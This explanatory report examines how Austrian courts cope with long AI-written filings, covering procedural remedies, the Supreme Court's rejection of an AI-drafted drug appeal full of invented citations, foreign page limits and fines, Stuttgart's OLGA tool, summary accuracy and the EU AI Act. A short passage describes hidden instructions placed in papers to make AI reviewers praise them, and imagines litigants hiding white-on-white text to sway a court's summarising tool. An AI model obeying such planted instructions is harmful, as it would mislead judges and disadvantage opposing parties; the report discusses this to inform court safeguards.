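In Austrian civil cases, the parties generally can't bring up new facts on appeal, so they have to present every fact they rely on to the first judge. If page 312 of a claim contains a fact that could change the outcome and the judge makes no finding on it, the appeal court can set the judgment aside and send the case back.

Lawyers respond to the same rule by writing more, as Fürlinger complained in parliament. They risk losing the case if they leave something out, and including too much does them very little harm.

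The threat of reversal does less than one might expect to deter an overworked judge from skimming. The ministry's staffing calculation appears to allow about 23 hours for an average damages claim at a regional court, and skimming a 400-page filing saves about ten. Even if every reversal meant redoing the whole case, the judge would lose time by skimming only if it led to a reversal more than 43% of the time. The parties would have to wait and pay for a second trial, so they depend on judges to read conscientiously even when skimming would save time.

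### Sending a filing back

Under §§ 84 and 85 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a court sends back a filing with a formal defect, such as a missing signature, and sets a deadline for correcting it. If the party meets the deadline, the filing counts as correct from the start.

Length is harder to treat as a defect. Under § 226, a claim must set out the facts "briefly and completely". A 200-page claim that would have fitted on ten pages, like the ones a Salzburg judge described, is not brief. But the Code sets no page limit, and a plaintiff can always argue that the length was needed for completeness.

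Judges can still ask for a shorter version. At the preparatory hearing, where they discuss the facts and the law with the parties and plan the trial, they can also have the plaintiff name the few points that matter. This is probably the best remedy a judge has today, and it works well with lawyers who know their case. It may work less well with people who had a chatbot write their claim, because they may not know what is in it.

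A court doesn't have to keep ordering corrections. In one decision published on the legal database JUSLINE, an applicant had submitted illegible filings in many cases and repeatedly ignored orders to correct them. The court concluded that this was deliberate and rejected the latest filing without setting a new deadline to correct it.

### Confused and repetitive filings

Section 86a(2) of the Code comes closest to giving courts a right not to deal with a filing. As the Supreme Court summarises it in a decision published on JUSLINE, a court must reject a filing without asking for a correction if it consists of confused, unclear or pointless remarks and does not reveal what the party wants. The court must also reject a filing that merely repeats points the court has already settled or assertions the party has already made. The court warns the party in the rejection and then puts any further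 filings of this sort on file.

Courts have used the provision mainly against people who can't accept that they have lost. In one decision on JUSLINE, a party to enforcement proceedings had made blanket accusations against judges and prosecutors and written of criminal networks in the justice system. The court told the party that it would file similar letters without considering or answering them. In another JUSLINE decision, a debtor had again challenged every judge at the higher regional court in Graz as biased, without giving a specific reason against any of them.

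People were writing such filings long before chatbots. In 1998 one person sent the Constitutional Court a series of them, sometimes only days apart. According to its decision, published on JUSLINE, the court found most of them so long-winded and so confused, incomprehensible or absurd that it could not deal with their substance.

A chatbot would have turned the same complaints into orderly paragraphs with headings and a clear request at the end. That makes § 86a(2) much less useful against AI-written filings. Such a filing may be just as wrong as the one sent to the Constitutional Court, but the text is rarely confused, and a judge can nearly always see what the person wants.

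The rule on repetition is more promising, because someone who answers every letter from the court with another 50 pages from a chatbot will soon repeat themselves. But the rule covers only filings that contain nothing but repetition. A single new fact on page 38 takes a filing outside the rule, so the judge still has to read the filing to check for one.

Rejecting a filing also takes work. In a case about the legal protection of a vulnerable adult, the person concerned sent the regional court in Linz several long filings in 2021 and 2022. The court rejected them in March 2022 and, according to the decision on JUSLINE, reproduced extracts from them, so someone must have read at least part of them. The court saves time mainly on filings that arrive after the warning, and even then someone has to check that they are of the same kind.

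Similar rules apply to insulting filings. In one case on JUSLINE, an appeal court fined a man €100 for the second time and warned him that it would put further insults on file without considering their content. Courts can also do this with unintelligible requests for legal aid. In a decision on JUSLINE, the Supreme Court let the lower court decide whether the applicant needed another correction order or had already been warned enough.

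### Late arguments and the cost of losing

Under § 179 of the Code, parties can present new facts and evidence until the hearing closes. The court can refuse them if the party was grossly at fault for not presenting them earlier and if admitting them would considerably delay the case. This helps when someone sends 150 new pages the night before the last hearing, but not when 400 pages arrive on the first day.

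The risk of having to pay the other side's lawyer ought to discourage hopeless claims, but it does little to discourage long ones, because the tariff doesn't depend on the number of pages and the bill doesn't include the judge's extra hours.

The Code also has a rule against abusive litigation. Under § 408, a court can order a losing party who has obviously sued wilfully to pay compensation if the winner asks for it. The Bundeskanzleramt's *Textgegenüberstellung* quotes this rule in its comparison of the current law with the government's bill against SLAPPs. People who sued because a chatbot told them they had a good case were probably careless, but it is hard to call that wilful.

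The bill would go further for these lawsuits against critics by making compensation also cover legal fees above the normal tariff, unless they were excessive. A similar rule for needlessly long filings would let a landlord who wins a deposit dispute recover what the lawyer charged for reading 400 pages. The bill would also let defendants ask the court to dismiss an obviously unfounded SLAPP early. Before agreeing, the court would have to respect the plaintiff's right to be heard and allow additional facts about whether the claim is justified, which would lead to another round of filings.

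### Criminal reports without a suspicion

Prosecutors have more freedom than judges. They may investigate only if there is an initial suspicion (*Anfangsverdacht*), which under § 1 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires specific indications that someone has committed an offence. If a report contains none, § 35c of the law on prosecutors' offices bars them from opening an investigation. They notify the sender, who can't apply to have the case continued.

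A prosecutor can dispose of an 80-page AI-written report quickly, without a hearing and without answering its arguments, but still has to read it first. Chatbots make it harder to see that such a report has no substance. An angry letter about a neighbour used to be easy to recognise. With dates, statutory provisions and a list of witnesses added, the same letter looks as if it contains specific indications, and somebody has to check whether it does.

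### The Graz drug appeal

The Supreme Court has dealt at length with one AI-written filing, which Hanschitz calls the first AI-generated appeal to reach the court. The case began in Graz, where the regional criminal court convicted a man on 21 May 2025 of bringing 3-CMC, a synthetic stimulant, from Romania to Austria and selling it with an accomplice. He had moved 922 grams by 9 January 2024 and another 2,000 grams by August of that year.

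He filed a *Nichtigkeitsbeschwerde*, a convicted person's appeal to the Supreme Court to annul a judgment, which is allowed only on grounds listed in the Code of Criminal Procedure. The appellant has to name each ground clearly and say which facts support it. Disagreeing with how the trial court weighed the evidence is not enough.

Five judges decided the appeal on 7 October 2025 without a public hearing. Their decision, Oberster Gerichtshof's *14 Os 95/25i* (2025), is only five pages long, and more than a page of it deals with the man's objections one by one. He complained that the judgment was unclear, but he had picked out a single sentence and ignored the rest of the reasoning. He said the trial court had overlooked evidence that medication and mental strain had affected him when he partly confessed to the police, but the part of the file he cited contained no such evidence. He also said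 the court had ignored three witnesses, but it had discussed two of them, and the third had never testified at the trial.

The remaining arguments were full of false references to the trial and to Supreme Court decisions, most of which either did not exist or were about something else. The judges wrote that "so-called 'artificial intelligence'" had evidently produced this part without any expert checking it. They found that it did not come close to naming a ground for annulment at the level of argument a supreme court can expect, and so could not be answered on its substance. They rejected the appeal and ordered the man to pay the costs.

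vienna.at's *"Apparently Without Professional Supervision" Lawyer Files Nullity Complaint with AI* treats the whole appeal as the work of AI, including the missing evidence about medication. The judges said so only of the part they refused to answer. They inferred it from the text, and the decision mentions no admission by the lawyer.

The judges refer only briefly to disciplinary rules, in a bracket after the remark about the missing check. They cite § 9 of the lawyers' code, which obliges lawyers to represent their clients conscientiously, and earlier case law on penalties for careless mistakes. Hanschitz thinks the bracket could be read as a call for the bar to take action. The judges did not order any such action, and they made only the client pay.

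He had also filed a separate appeal, a *Berufung*, which the Supreme Court passed on to the higher regional court in Graz.

### How far the decision reaches

The court refused to deal with the appeal because it did not meet the formal requirements, though newspapers and lawyers reported the decision as a refusal to deal with AI-written text. The court would have given the same answer to an equally bad appeal written by a person, and a full reply to an AI-written appeal with correct references.

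A claim at first instance has no comparable hurdle. The plaintiff has to state facts, offer evidence and say what the court should order. Legal arguments are optional, because judges are expected to know the law. If a tenant demands a €1,500 deposit back and cites five invented Supreme Court decisions, the judge can ignore the decisions but still has to find out whether the landlord owes the money.

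Invented facts are different, because a plaintiff who can't prove them loses. But that happens at the end of the case, after the judge has read the claim and heard the witnesses.

The decision saved the judges from writing a reply, which is worth something to a court that has to publish reasons. But the problem Kanduth described is reading, and someone still had to look for the cited decisions to learn that most of them did not exist.

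The decision is most useful in other appeals with strict formal requirements, where parties generally need a lawyer. Lawyers can read the decision and have a licence to protect. It will have much less effect on people who write their own claims at a district court, few of whom have heard of it.

### The minister's reform of civil procedure

On the first day of the protest, Justice Minister Sporrer announced changes to civil procedure. According to *trend*, the changes are meant to push parties harder to present their arguments and evidence early, which she said would tighten proceedings and prevent unnecessary delays. She gave no details, and there was no sign of a draft bill by early December.

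Early deadlines for arguments would help judges know at the outset what a case is about, but they could also make filings even longer. If courts exclude late arguments more strictly, parties have more reason to put every argument they might need into the first filing, which is easy with a chatbot. A reform that demands arguments early would therefore work better if it also limited their length.

Germany is considering a similar change for its administrative courts. Judges there can currently refuse late submissions, and under a justice ministry draft they would normally be expected to, according to the law firm GÖRG (2026). The draft would also have them concentrate on the facts the parties present, although they would remain responsible for establishing the facts themselves. GÖRG warns that this could disadvantage citizens, because public authorities usually have lawyers or their own legal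 departments.

Austria is also changing its administrative procedure. Heute's *Knallhart-Reform gegen Verzögerungs-Tricks vor Gericht* (2026) reports that a draft law against stalling went out for consultation in 2026. The draft comes from Alexander Pröll, the state secretary whom the associations want at their summit, and is separate from Sporrer's plans for the civil courts.

The review of tasks has produced some smaller changes to civil procedure. In July, Sporrer said that 63 of the more than 200 proposals were ready to be carried out and that work on seven had begun, according to trend's *Sporrer will Laiengerichtsbarkeit "neu denken"* (2026). One of the seven is a fee against sham appeals. When a judge announces a civil judgment at the end of a hearing, a party who might want to appeal has to say so, and the judge then has to write out the full reasons. Some of these parties never appeal,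 so the judge has written the full reasons unnecessarily.

The draft set the fee for announcing an appeal at a quarter of the normal appeal fee. In its comment on the draft, *Entwurf eines Budgetbegleitgesetzes 2027-2028* (2026), the union GÖD asked for at least half, to be credited to anyone who does appeal. In cases below a set value, parties can appeal only on points of law and for the most serious procedural errors. The draft raised this limit from €2,700 to €3,500, but the union wanted at least €5,000 because the old limit dated from 2009.

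In claims below that limit, judges have less reason to fear that an appeal court will fault their findings of fact. Otherwise, the changes reduce how much judges have to write but don't require anyone to submit shorter filings. The union called the whole package "a drop on a hot stone", the German equivalent of "a drop in the ocean".

### Page limits

Other countries have tried rules that Austria doesn't have, and American courts have the most experience with limits on length. In US federal appeals, the main brief is limited to 30 pages or 13,000 words unless the court allows more. A 400-page filing with 300 words a page would be about nine times the word limit. Clerks can check the length in seconds without reading the text.

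The limit applies to appeals, where the facts are already on record. The complaint that opens a lawsuit has no general length limit, but it must be a "short and plain statement", a requirement similar to the Austrian "briefly and completely". American judges do enforce this. In September 2025 a federal judge in Florida struck out Donald Trump's 85-page complaint against The New York Times and gave him 28 days to file one of no more than 40 pages. Trump filed a 40-page version in October.

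The limit worked in that case, and it took the judge one short order. But Trump had lawyers who could decide what to cut. A single example also can't show whether limits reduce the total amount of reading, since a party with a chatbot can respond to a 40-page limit by filing ten motions. The American dockets already have more entries per case than before ChatGPT, so a page limit would also need a limit on the number of filings.

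### Duties to disclose and check

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required parties to declare in the first paragraph of a document that it contains AI-generated content, if it does. A judge who sees the declaration knows that the citations need checking.

Most known cases involve people who ignored the disclosure rule. In Hussein v. Canada (2025), an immigration lawyer relied on an AI research tool that produced non-existent decisions, and disclosed this only after the court asked several times. The court ordered the lawyer to pay 100 Canadian dollars. A disclosure duty works worst with the people it is aimed at, because those who don't check their text are also unlikely to read the court's notices. It also becomes less informative as AI use spreads, and if nearly everyone drafts with AI, judges learn nothing from the declarations.

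In 2023 the federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed requiring lawyers and unrepresented parties to certify that a person had checked any AI-written text, but it dropped the plan the following year. The certificate would have added little for lawyers, who already had to answer for the accuracy of what they signed.

### Fines

The best-known fine is from Mata v. Avianca, a New York case in which two lawyers submitted court decisions invented by ChatGPT. In June 2023 the judge ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. Courts in other countries have since faced the same problem, and Hanschitz mentions Canada, New Zealand and Australia.

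The New York fine made headlines around the world, but the number of known cases of false citations has kept growing. Fines may have prevented some cases, but they have not solved the problem. They also punish false citations, not length, so a 400-page claim in which every reference is correct would go unpunished.

German courts and politicians are having the same discussion. Lausitzer Rundschau's *Justiz in Brandenburg* (2026) discusses whether it would help to fine citizens who go to court with 800 pages of AI material. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig wants to reform procedural law because of AI, according to *Hubig will Prozessrecht wegen KI-Klagenflut reformieren* (2026). Roloff's *100 Jahre Arbeitsgerichtsgesetz* (2026) considers how the labour courts could respond to rising case numbers and to AI filings that make each case bigger.

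An association of German judges and prosecutors has called for family courts to be able to ask for an advance payment in more kinds of case, including applications that merely repeat earlier ones the court has already dealt with properly (Reeßing, 2026, *Den Rechtsstaat nicht nur KI-fähig, sondern auch KI-fest machen!*). Unlike a fine, an advance payment takes effect before the judge has done the work. The Austrian rule on repetition has the same target but does not charge the sender.

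### Who would bear the limits

All these remedies are hardest on people without a lawyer. Lawyers know which facts matter and can cut a claim to 20 pages without losing any of them. A tenant without a lawyer may not know whether the case depends on the handover date or the colour of the walls, so it is reasonable to include both. A €100 fine that is a nuisance to a company takes a week's food money from someone living on benefits.

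Two Canadian cases from 2025 make an uncomfortable comparison. The lawyer in the Hussein case paid 100 dollars. In Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi, the same court removed a self-represented man's papers from the file because he had used AI without declaring it and had cited a decision that did not exist.

Part of this disadvantage has shrunk, because people who can produce 400 pages with a chatbot can just as easily produce 20. The chatbot may, however, leave out a decisive fact. A court can guard against that by letting people add the fact later if they were not grossly at fault, as § 179 already allows.

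Long filings also hurt people who receive them and have no lawyer. A tenant whose landlord sends 200 AI-written pages has to read them alone, so a page limit would protect that tenant more than it would protect a company with a legal department.

Under § 86a(2), the court gives a warning before it starts putting filings away unanswered. A page limit could work the same way. The court would send back the first overlong filing with an explanation and a deadline, and the party would keep the original filing date. The court could reserve fines for lawyers and for people who carry on after a warning. District court staff could help people without a lawyer shorten a claim on an office day, but that would take staff time, which the courts are also short of.

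Forms might make many of these sanctions unnecessary. A German bill on online proceedings for small claims would have courts collect the facts of a case in a structured way. In a statement to the Bundestag, Mielke supported giving such proceedings their own part of the code. A form can have separate fields for when the tenant moved out, how much the deposit was and what the landlord wrote, with room for a few sentences in each. Among the American complaints, recognisable AI prose was much rarer on court forms than in freely written text, though people who choose a form may differ from those who don't.

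Fürlinger, by contrast, told parliament that legal aid and the procedure for challenging a biased judge were bureaucratic excesses in urgent need of reform. Simpler legal aid forms would help everyone, but stricter conditions would leave more people without a lawyer, and many of them would ask a chatbot to write their claim.

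## Whether AI tools can do the reading for judges

A language model can summarize a 400-page filing on one page in a minute or two. The Justice Ministry has no money for more judges and hopes that such tools will relieve the existing ones. A judge who reads only the summary saves 13 to 20 hours, but then decides on the basis of a text that neither party wrote. If the judge also reads the whole filing, the summary saves very little time.

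### What the courts have and what the ministry has promised

Januschewsky cites Martin Hackl, the ministry's chief digital officer, as saying that Austrian courts have used AI for more than ten years to analyse text, anonymise judgments and search for legal sources. Januschewsky thinks these tools work because each has a narrow task and someone can check the result. For example, a clerk can check a ten-page anonymised judgment in a few minutes for remaining names and for other details that could identify a person, such as a village and a profession.

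In her June answer to parliament, Sporrer wrote that the ministry was steadily adding AI functions that prepare information, automate legal research, organise documents and extract structured data. She expects them to free staff for complex legal work but did not estimate how many hours they would save. Most of these functions help people find and sort documents, but the announced tool for summarising files would process a party's arguments before the judge reads them. Januschewsky, who doubts that it will work, mentions no date for its introduction.

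In the September interview carried by News.at, Kanduth complained that the ministry had told judges they would get AI tools but had so far not involved them. Taken literally, this is a complaint about consultation, though Januschewsky retells it as one about tools that judges can't use yet. In November Summer wrote that the judges' representatives had repeatedly asked for up-to-date research tools like those already on the market, most recently in a working group called *KI in der Justiz* ("AI in the justice system"). By then they could put their requests to the ministry directly, but they were still asking for the tools.

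Summer wants the research tools because lawyers can buy them, and a judge without them is at a disadvantage when checking what the lawyers submit. This reason has little to do with posts. She also points out that judges helped to test the digital court file, so the associations are hardly opposed to technology.

### GovGPT and the two electronic files

On 26 September, the day APA published Kanduth's complaint, the office of State Secretary Alexander Pröll announced that AI was being introduced into "the electronic file", meaning the ELAK, the system in which the federal administration handles its own business. According to the press release, APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), officials will be able to ask questions about a file, have it summarised and search shared folders. The government wants to finish introducing AI by the end of 2026 and thinks it could be particularly useful for answering parliamentary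 questions and requests for information.

The new functions in the ELAK may help Sporrer's officials answer questions from parliament, but they won't help a judge with a 400-page claim, because judges work with a separate digital court file that holds the claims, replies and evidence in their cases. The two projects are easy to confuse because the ministry wants every court to have the digital court file by the end of 2026 too.

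GovGPT is a chatbot for the federal administration, where about 20,000 employees can use it to write and summarise texts and to work with their own documents. On 16 October, the last day of the protest week, *Ministerin Kneissl?* (Kapellari, 2026) reported in the Kronen Zeitung that the chatbot was giving false answers and was now annoying people in the justice system as well. The headline refers to Karin Kneissl, who left office as foreign minister in 2019, so GovGPT had apparently presented her as a current minister.

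Most Austrians would notice GovGPT's mistake at once, but a judge who reads only a summary can't tell that it leaves out a date on page 312. However, GovGPT's mistakes are a poor guide to how well a court tool would perform, because a chatbot that answers a question about politics from its training data may be relying on old information, while a summarising tool works from the file itself.

### The diesel assistant in Stuttgart

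The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart has the best-documented tool of this kind. Thousands of car owners had sued manufacturers over software that reduced nitrogen oxide emissions only during official tests, and almost every first-instance judgment went to appeal. In 2023 the court had more than 13,000 diesel appeals pending, with hundreds more arriving every month. Appeal documents were often more than 180 pages long. Much of the text came from law firms' templates, but the relevant details were not always in the same place.

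The court developed an assistant called OLGA with IBM and the state's justice ministry and launched it in 2022. Spoenle (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, describes how it works:

1. OLGA searches the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply for details that the judges have specified, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether there was a recall.
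2. It assigns the appeal to a group of similar cases, which the judges have defined from their own earlier decisions. If it finds contradictory details, a judge decides where the case belongs.
3. Judges filter the cases. They can, for example, schedule all appeals about one engine from one law firm for the same day.
4. If the judges want to reject an appeal as plainly unfounded without a hearing, OLGA inserts the price, purchase date and mileage into their standard text.
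5. Judges can open every detail at the place in the document where OLGA found it. They make the decision themselves.

In June 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that buyers could get 5% to 15% of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had not deceived them on purpose. But a buyer gets nothing if the use of the car and its remaining value together have already made up for the price. For a new car, German courts usually calculate this as follows:

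- benefit of use = purchase price × kilometres driven ÷ expected lifetime kilometres
- no compensation if benefit of use + remaining value ≥ purchase price

If a car cost €30,000, has done 150,000 of an expected 250,000 kilometres and would still sell for €13,000, the benefit of use is €18,000. Together with the resale value, that makes €31,000, which is more than the purchase price, so the claim fails. The project team planned to connect OLGA to a commercial database of car values so that it could find such cases automatically. In 2024 the four specialised panels tested the new procedure on up to 100 appeals each, asking the parties for missing data such as the current mileage. They then gradually extended it to all pending appeals.

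By autumn 2025 the court had disposed of over 23,000 of more than 28,000 diesel appeals, but it's unclear how many of those disposals were due to OLGA. The 2023 ruling had answered the main legal question, which makes it easier to settle or drop a case, and the diesel litigation declined in 2025. Spoenle, who clearly favours the system, doesn't report an error rate or the hours saved per case. Comparing Stuttgart with an appeal court that dealt with diesel cases without such a tool would be more informative.

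OLGA also had a partial setback soon after its launch. An adviser to the European Court of Justice questioned the existing case law, and with the law unsettled, the panels could not make full use of the prepared rejections until the higher courts had ruled.

The judges chose which details OLGA looks for, so when it can't find one, such as the mileage, they see an empty field. That works because the same few details decide most diesel appeals. In a 400-page claim about an inheritance or a dismissal, nobody knows the decisive facts beforehand, and a freely written summary has no empty fields to show what is missing. An Austrian version of OLGA would probably help with claims over loan processing fees or online casino losses, which are also numerous and similar, but it would do much less for the filings that Kanduth described.

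The ministry could copy how the court built it. Judges from the diesel panels worked with the programmers on the requirements from the first workshops onward, and the project took about six months from idea to introduction. Kanduth says Austrian judges have not been involved in this way.

### Other court projects

In beck-aktuell's *Zu viel Doppelarbeit und Doppelausgaben* (2026), former German justice minister Brigitte Zypries lists several other court tools. FRAUKE helps with air passengers' claims, and TabeA and EMIL help with asylum cases. Lower Saxony began developing MAKI in 2023. Its first version has a chat function inside the electronic file, sorts cases into categories and suggests decisions. Several states have been working on a second version since 2024 with federal funding.

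Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are training their own language model for the justice system. They are working with the University of Cologne and the Technical University of Munich, and the project hired its first researchers in October 2024, according to the North Rhine-Westphalian parliament (Landtag NRW).

Zypries says that, as far as she knows, only the software for anonymising judgments is in reasonably wide use. She blames different IT systems and each state's belief that its own product will be better. Austria has a single justice ministry for all its ordinary courts, so a good tool could reach every judge much faster there.

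Germany's social courts, where the increase in AI-written filings is clearest, are starting by using AI for clerical work. A federal and state working group wants to decide by spring 2027 whether the courts can share an AI system that could assign file numbers, match documents to cases and monitor deadlines. Zypries would also let AI pick out the main arguments in a filing, as long as a judge then handles the case.

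In 2025 Christopher McNall, a British judge in the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax cases, disclosed using Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents in a dispute over disclosure. McNall treated the summaries as a first draft and checked them for accuracy. The case suited this use because it had no hearing and McNall did not have to decide whether anyone was telling the truth.

### How much a summary leaves out

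In an early test of AI summaries in 2024, the Australian financial regulator ASIC had a model summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave its summaries 47% of the possible points and gave those by ASIC staff 81%. They also thought that such summaries could create more work than they saved, because they would need checking. The model, Llama 2, dated from 2023 and is now long out of date.

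A year later the testing company Vals AI compared legal AI products with lawyers. In its February 2025 report, the best product was clearly better than the lawyers at summarising documents, scoring 77.2% to their 50.3%. The documents and scoring differed from those in the Australian test, so comparing the two gives only a rough measure of progress. Models have improved a great deal since that report.

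A score of 77% still leaves a lot missing or wrong, and even a much better tool can fail on a long file because it has many chances to miss something. Suppose a filing contains 20 points that matter and the tool picks up each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − *p*²⁰.

| Chance of picking up each point | Chance of missing at least one of 20 |
|---|---|
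| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

In practice, a tool that misses one point may be more likely to miss a related one, and many omissions would not change the outcome. The calculation still shows why a single accuracy figure can be more reassuring than it should be.

The ministry could measure what the tool's summaries omit before introducing it. It could take a few hundred closed cases from the electronic files, ask judges to list the facts that decided each one, and count how many the summaries leave out. The test should include badly written claims by people without a lawyer, because judges most want help with those.

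Page references, like those in OLGA, make false statements easy to find, but they don't help judges find omissions, because omitted material has no page reference.

### Klampfer's objection

Claudia Klampfer, the Salzburg judge who described 200-page claims with ten pages of substance, sees incomplete summaries as the main problem. If one makes her overlook a point, her judgment is defective and the next court will overturn it. Januschewsky concludes that the work moves to the higher court rather than disappearing, and that using AI to summarise an AI-written claim combines two sources of error.

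Klampfer is right about the law, at least where the missing point could have changed the outcome. But a judge with a workload of 120% may not have time to read all 400 pages carefully, and a tired judge who skims can miss the sentence on page 312 as easily as a model can. If the tool misses fewer points than a skimming judge, using it would lead to fewer overturned judgments. Neither Klampfer nor the ministry has figures on this, so the objection justifies testing the tool but not yet rejecting it.

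Judges could also read the filing themselves and then ask the tool whether any page contradicts their account of the facts. This would catch mistakes and meet Klampfer's objection, but it would save no reading time.

The plaintiff could also check the summary at the preparatory hearing and say what is missing. This has the same weakness as asking plaintiffs to name their main points, because those who had a chatbot write the claim might not know what is missing. The judge would still have to consider a decisive fact that was in the filing but not in the summary.

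Parties may also start writing their filings for AI tools. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. A litigant could put a similar instruction into a claim in white text on a white background, where a judge wouldn't see it. Courts can filter out hidden text, but they can't stop people from repeating their strongest point in every chapter if they have heard that this sways the AI. And if people expect software to read their filings, they have even less reason to keep them short.

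### The judge's duty to decide in person

Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, an independent judge has to establish the facts, hear the parties, decide and give comprehensible reasons. In *Muss es ein Mensch sein?*, Kunesch (2024) examines whether that judge must be human. The Convention's drafters assumed so, but the text doesn't say it. Since 2020 the European Court of Human Rights has also required states to choose judges for their professional competence and moral integrity, and Kunesch is unsure whether AI could ever meet the moral standard. She doesn't rule out that the court might one day accept an AI system as a judge.

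Some of Kunesch's remarks on what AI can't do are out of date, since she wrote them in February 2024. They matter little for a summarising tool, because a human judge would still hear the witnesses and sign the judgment. It is harder to say whether a judge has established the facts if software selected which ones the judge saw.

Austrian judges already rely on other people's reading. Legal assistants prepare large files for them, and on appeal panels one judge usually studies the file and reports to the others. That makes it hard to argue that every judge must personally read every page. But a judge can ask an assistant why something is missing from the notes, and the assistant who left it out can explain that choice. A language model will also produce an explanation if asked, but it may not reflect the actual reason for the omission.

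In a joint paper, the heads of Germany's higher regional courts write that users must be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026). Otherwise, they warn, people lose control and the system in effect acts on its own. They say a person can retrace each step of older systems with fixed rules, as in a decision tree, but cannot do so in the same way with neural networks.

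The general risks the presidents list also include automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer more than one's own doubts, and the default effect, the tendency to leave a suggestion as it is. A draft judgment with the facts already filled in encourages both. Overworked judges would gain most from such a draft but have the least time to check it, so the shortage of judges makes the risk greater.

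### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes strict duties on AI for certain high-risk purposes. One such purpose is helping a court to research and interpret facts or law, or to apply the law to a particular case. The rule covers tools that courts use or that others use on their behalf, but not a chatbot that a tenant uses to write a claim.

Purely administrative help falls outside the high-risk category if it doesn't affect how a court decides a case. The Act's introductory notes (recitals) give anonymising judgments as an example. The category also excludes systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. The presidents of the higher regional courts point out that software isn't AI under the Act if it follows only fixed if-then rules written by people, so the formula for diesel compensation would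 not count as AI on its own.

| Use in a court | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Anonymising judgments | no |
| Sorting incoming documents | no |
| Researching the law for a pending case | yes |
| Summarising a party's arguments for the judge | yes, unless it counts as merely preparatory |
| Suggesting a decision | yes |

Klampfer's objection makes it difficult for the ministry to argue that its summarising tool only prepares the judge's work. If an incomplete summary can lead to a wrong judgment, the summary materially influences the decision. The ministry would have a stronger argument for a tool that only creates an index for judges and directs them to the original pages.

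The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and state how accurate it is. The system must keep records of its use and allow people to oversee it effectively, which includes making them aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The court administration has to appoint trained people to oversee the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. If the ministry develops the tool itself, it has both sets of duties. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of AI's role in it.

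These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in courts, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as passed in 2024 also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems they already use comply.

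The Austrian ministry could therefore introduce a summarising tool in 2027 without the Act requiring it to state the tool's accuracy. The ministry would still have to comply with data protection law and the right to a fair trial, and an appeal court could still overturn a defective judgment. It would be sensible to publish test results anyway, since judges will want to see them before they rely on the tool.

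### Why the ministry wants to wait before recalculating

Sporrer has a good reason to put off revising the staffing calculation until the courts are used to digital files and AI. A reform soon made the ministry's old survey of prosecutors useless. A survey now would cover judges who are still learning the new system, so its results might be wrong within two years.

AI makes this reasoning less convincing, because the tools keep changing and the courts may never be settled enough to measure. Even if the trial period lasted only two years and a new survey took one more year, the results would probably first be used in the 2030 budget.

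Sporrer refuses new posts for lack of money and has not made them depend on the recalculation. Until that is finished, the old calculation, which shows a shortage of more than 200 judges, still applies. Waiting hurts prosecutors more than judges, because prosecutors have no published official figure to cite until then.

At an average workload of 115%, judges do 46 hours' work in what should be a 40-hour week, so AI tools would have to save them six hours, or 13%, to replace the missing judges' posts. In the district courts, where the workload is 120%, the tools would have to save eight hours out of 48, or 17%. These figures don't include any extra time that judges spend on longer filings. Summer likewise writes that AI for handling AI-written filings is at first only a response to an extra burden, and can't make up for a shortage that has existed for years.

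Savings on that scale are possible if the tools also help with research and drafting. But waiting for those savings would be a bigger risk for the ministry than hiring now. New judges need several years of training, so if the savings don't come, a decision to hire in 2030 would bring relief only well into the 2030s. If the ministry hires 320 people now and AI then makes them unnecessary, it can leave posts empty as people retire. About 100 judges and prosecutors retire each year, so the surplus would be gone in a little over three years.
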